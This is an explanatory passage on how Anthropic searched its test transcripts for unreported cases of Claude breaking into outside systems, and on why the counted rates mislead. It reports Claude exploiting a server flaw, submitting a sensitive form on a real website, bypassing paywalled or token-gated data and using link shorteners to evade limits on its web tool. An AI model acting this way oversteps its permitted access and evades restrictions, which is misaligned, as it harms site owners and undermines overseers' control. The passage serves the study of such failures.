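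### Searching the logs

A company can also look for failures that nobody reported. In 2026, Anthropic searched records of its own tests for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan uncovered three incidents. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and those contained a fourth incident.

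Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These counts give very different rates. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither rate is the probability that Claude will break into a system when it has the chance, because the larger collection includes many kinds of work in which the opportunity never arose, and the smaller one left out some transcripts in which it did.

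The conditions were also unlike public use. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and the safeguards that come with released models were switched off. The tests were designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so they showed what the model did when the environment was open only by accident.

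Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

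Some of these actions happened during evaluations, so those tests put Claude in situations where it could misbehave. They may have failed to flag the behaviour because they scored something else, such as whether Claude completed its task. A model that gets past a paywall to find the right answer could earn full marks. Most of these cases would then be failures that nobody had written a test for, rather than failures too rare for a test to catch. To show that they were also rare, Anthropic would have to count the runs in which Claude met a similar restriction and respected it.
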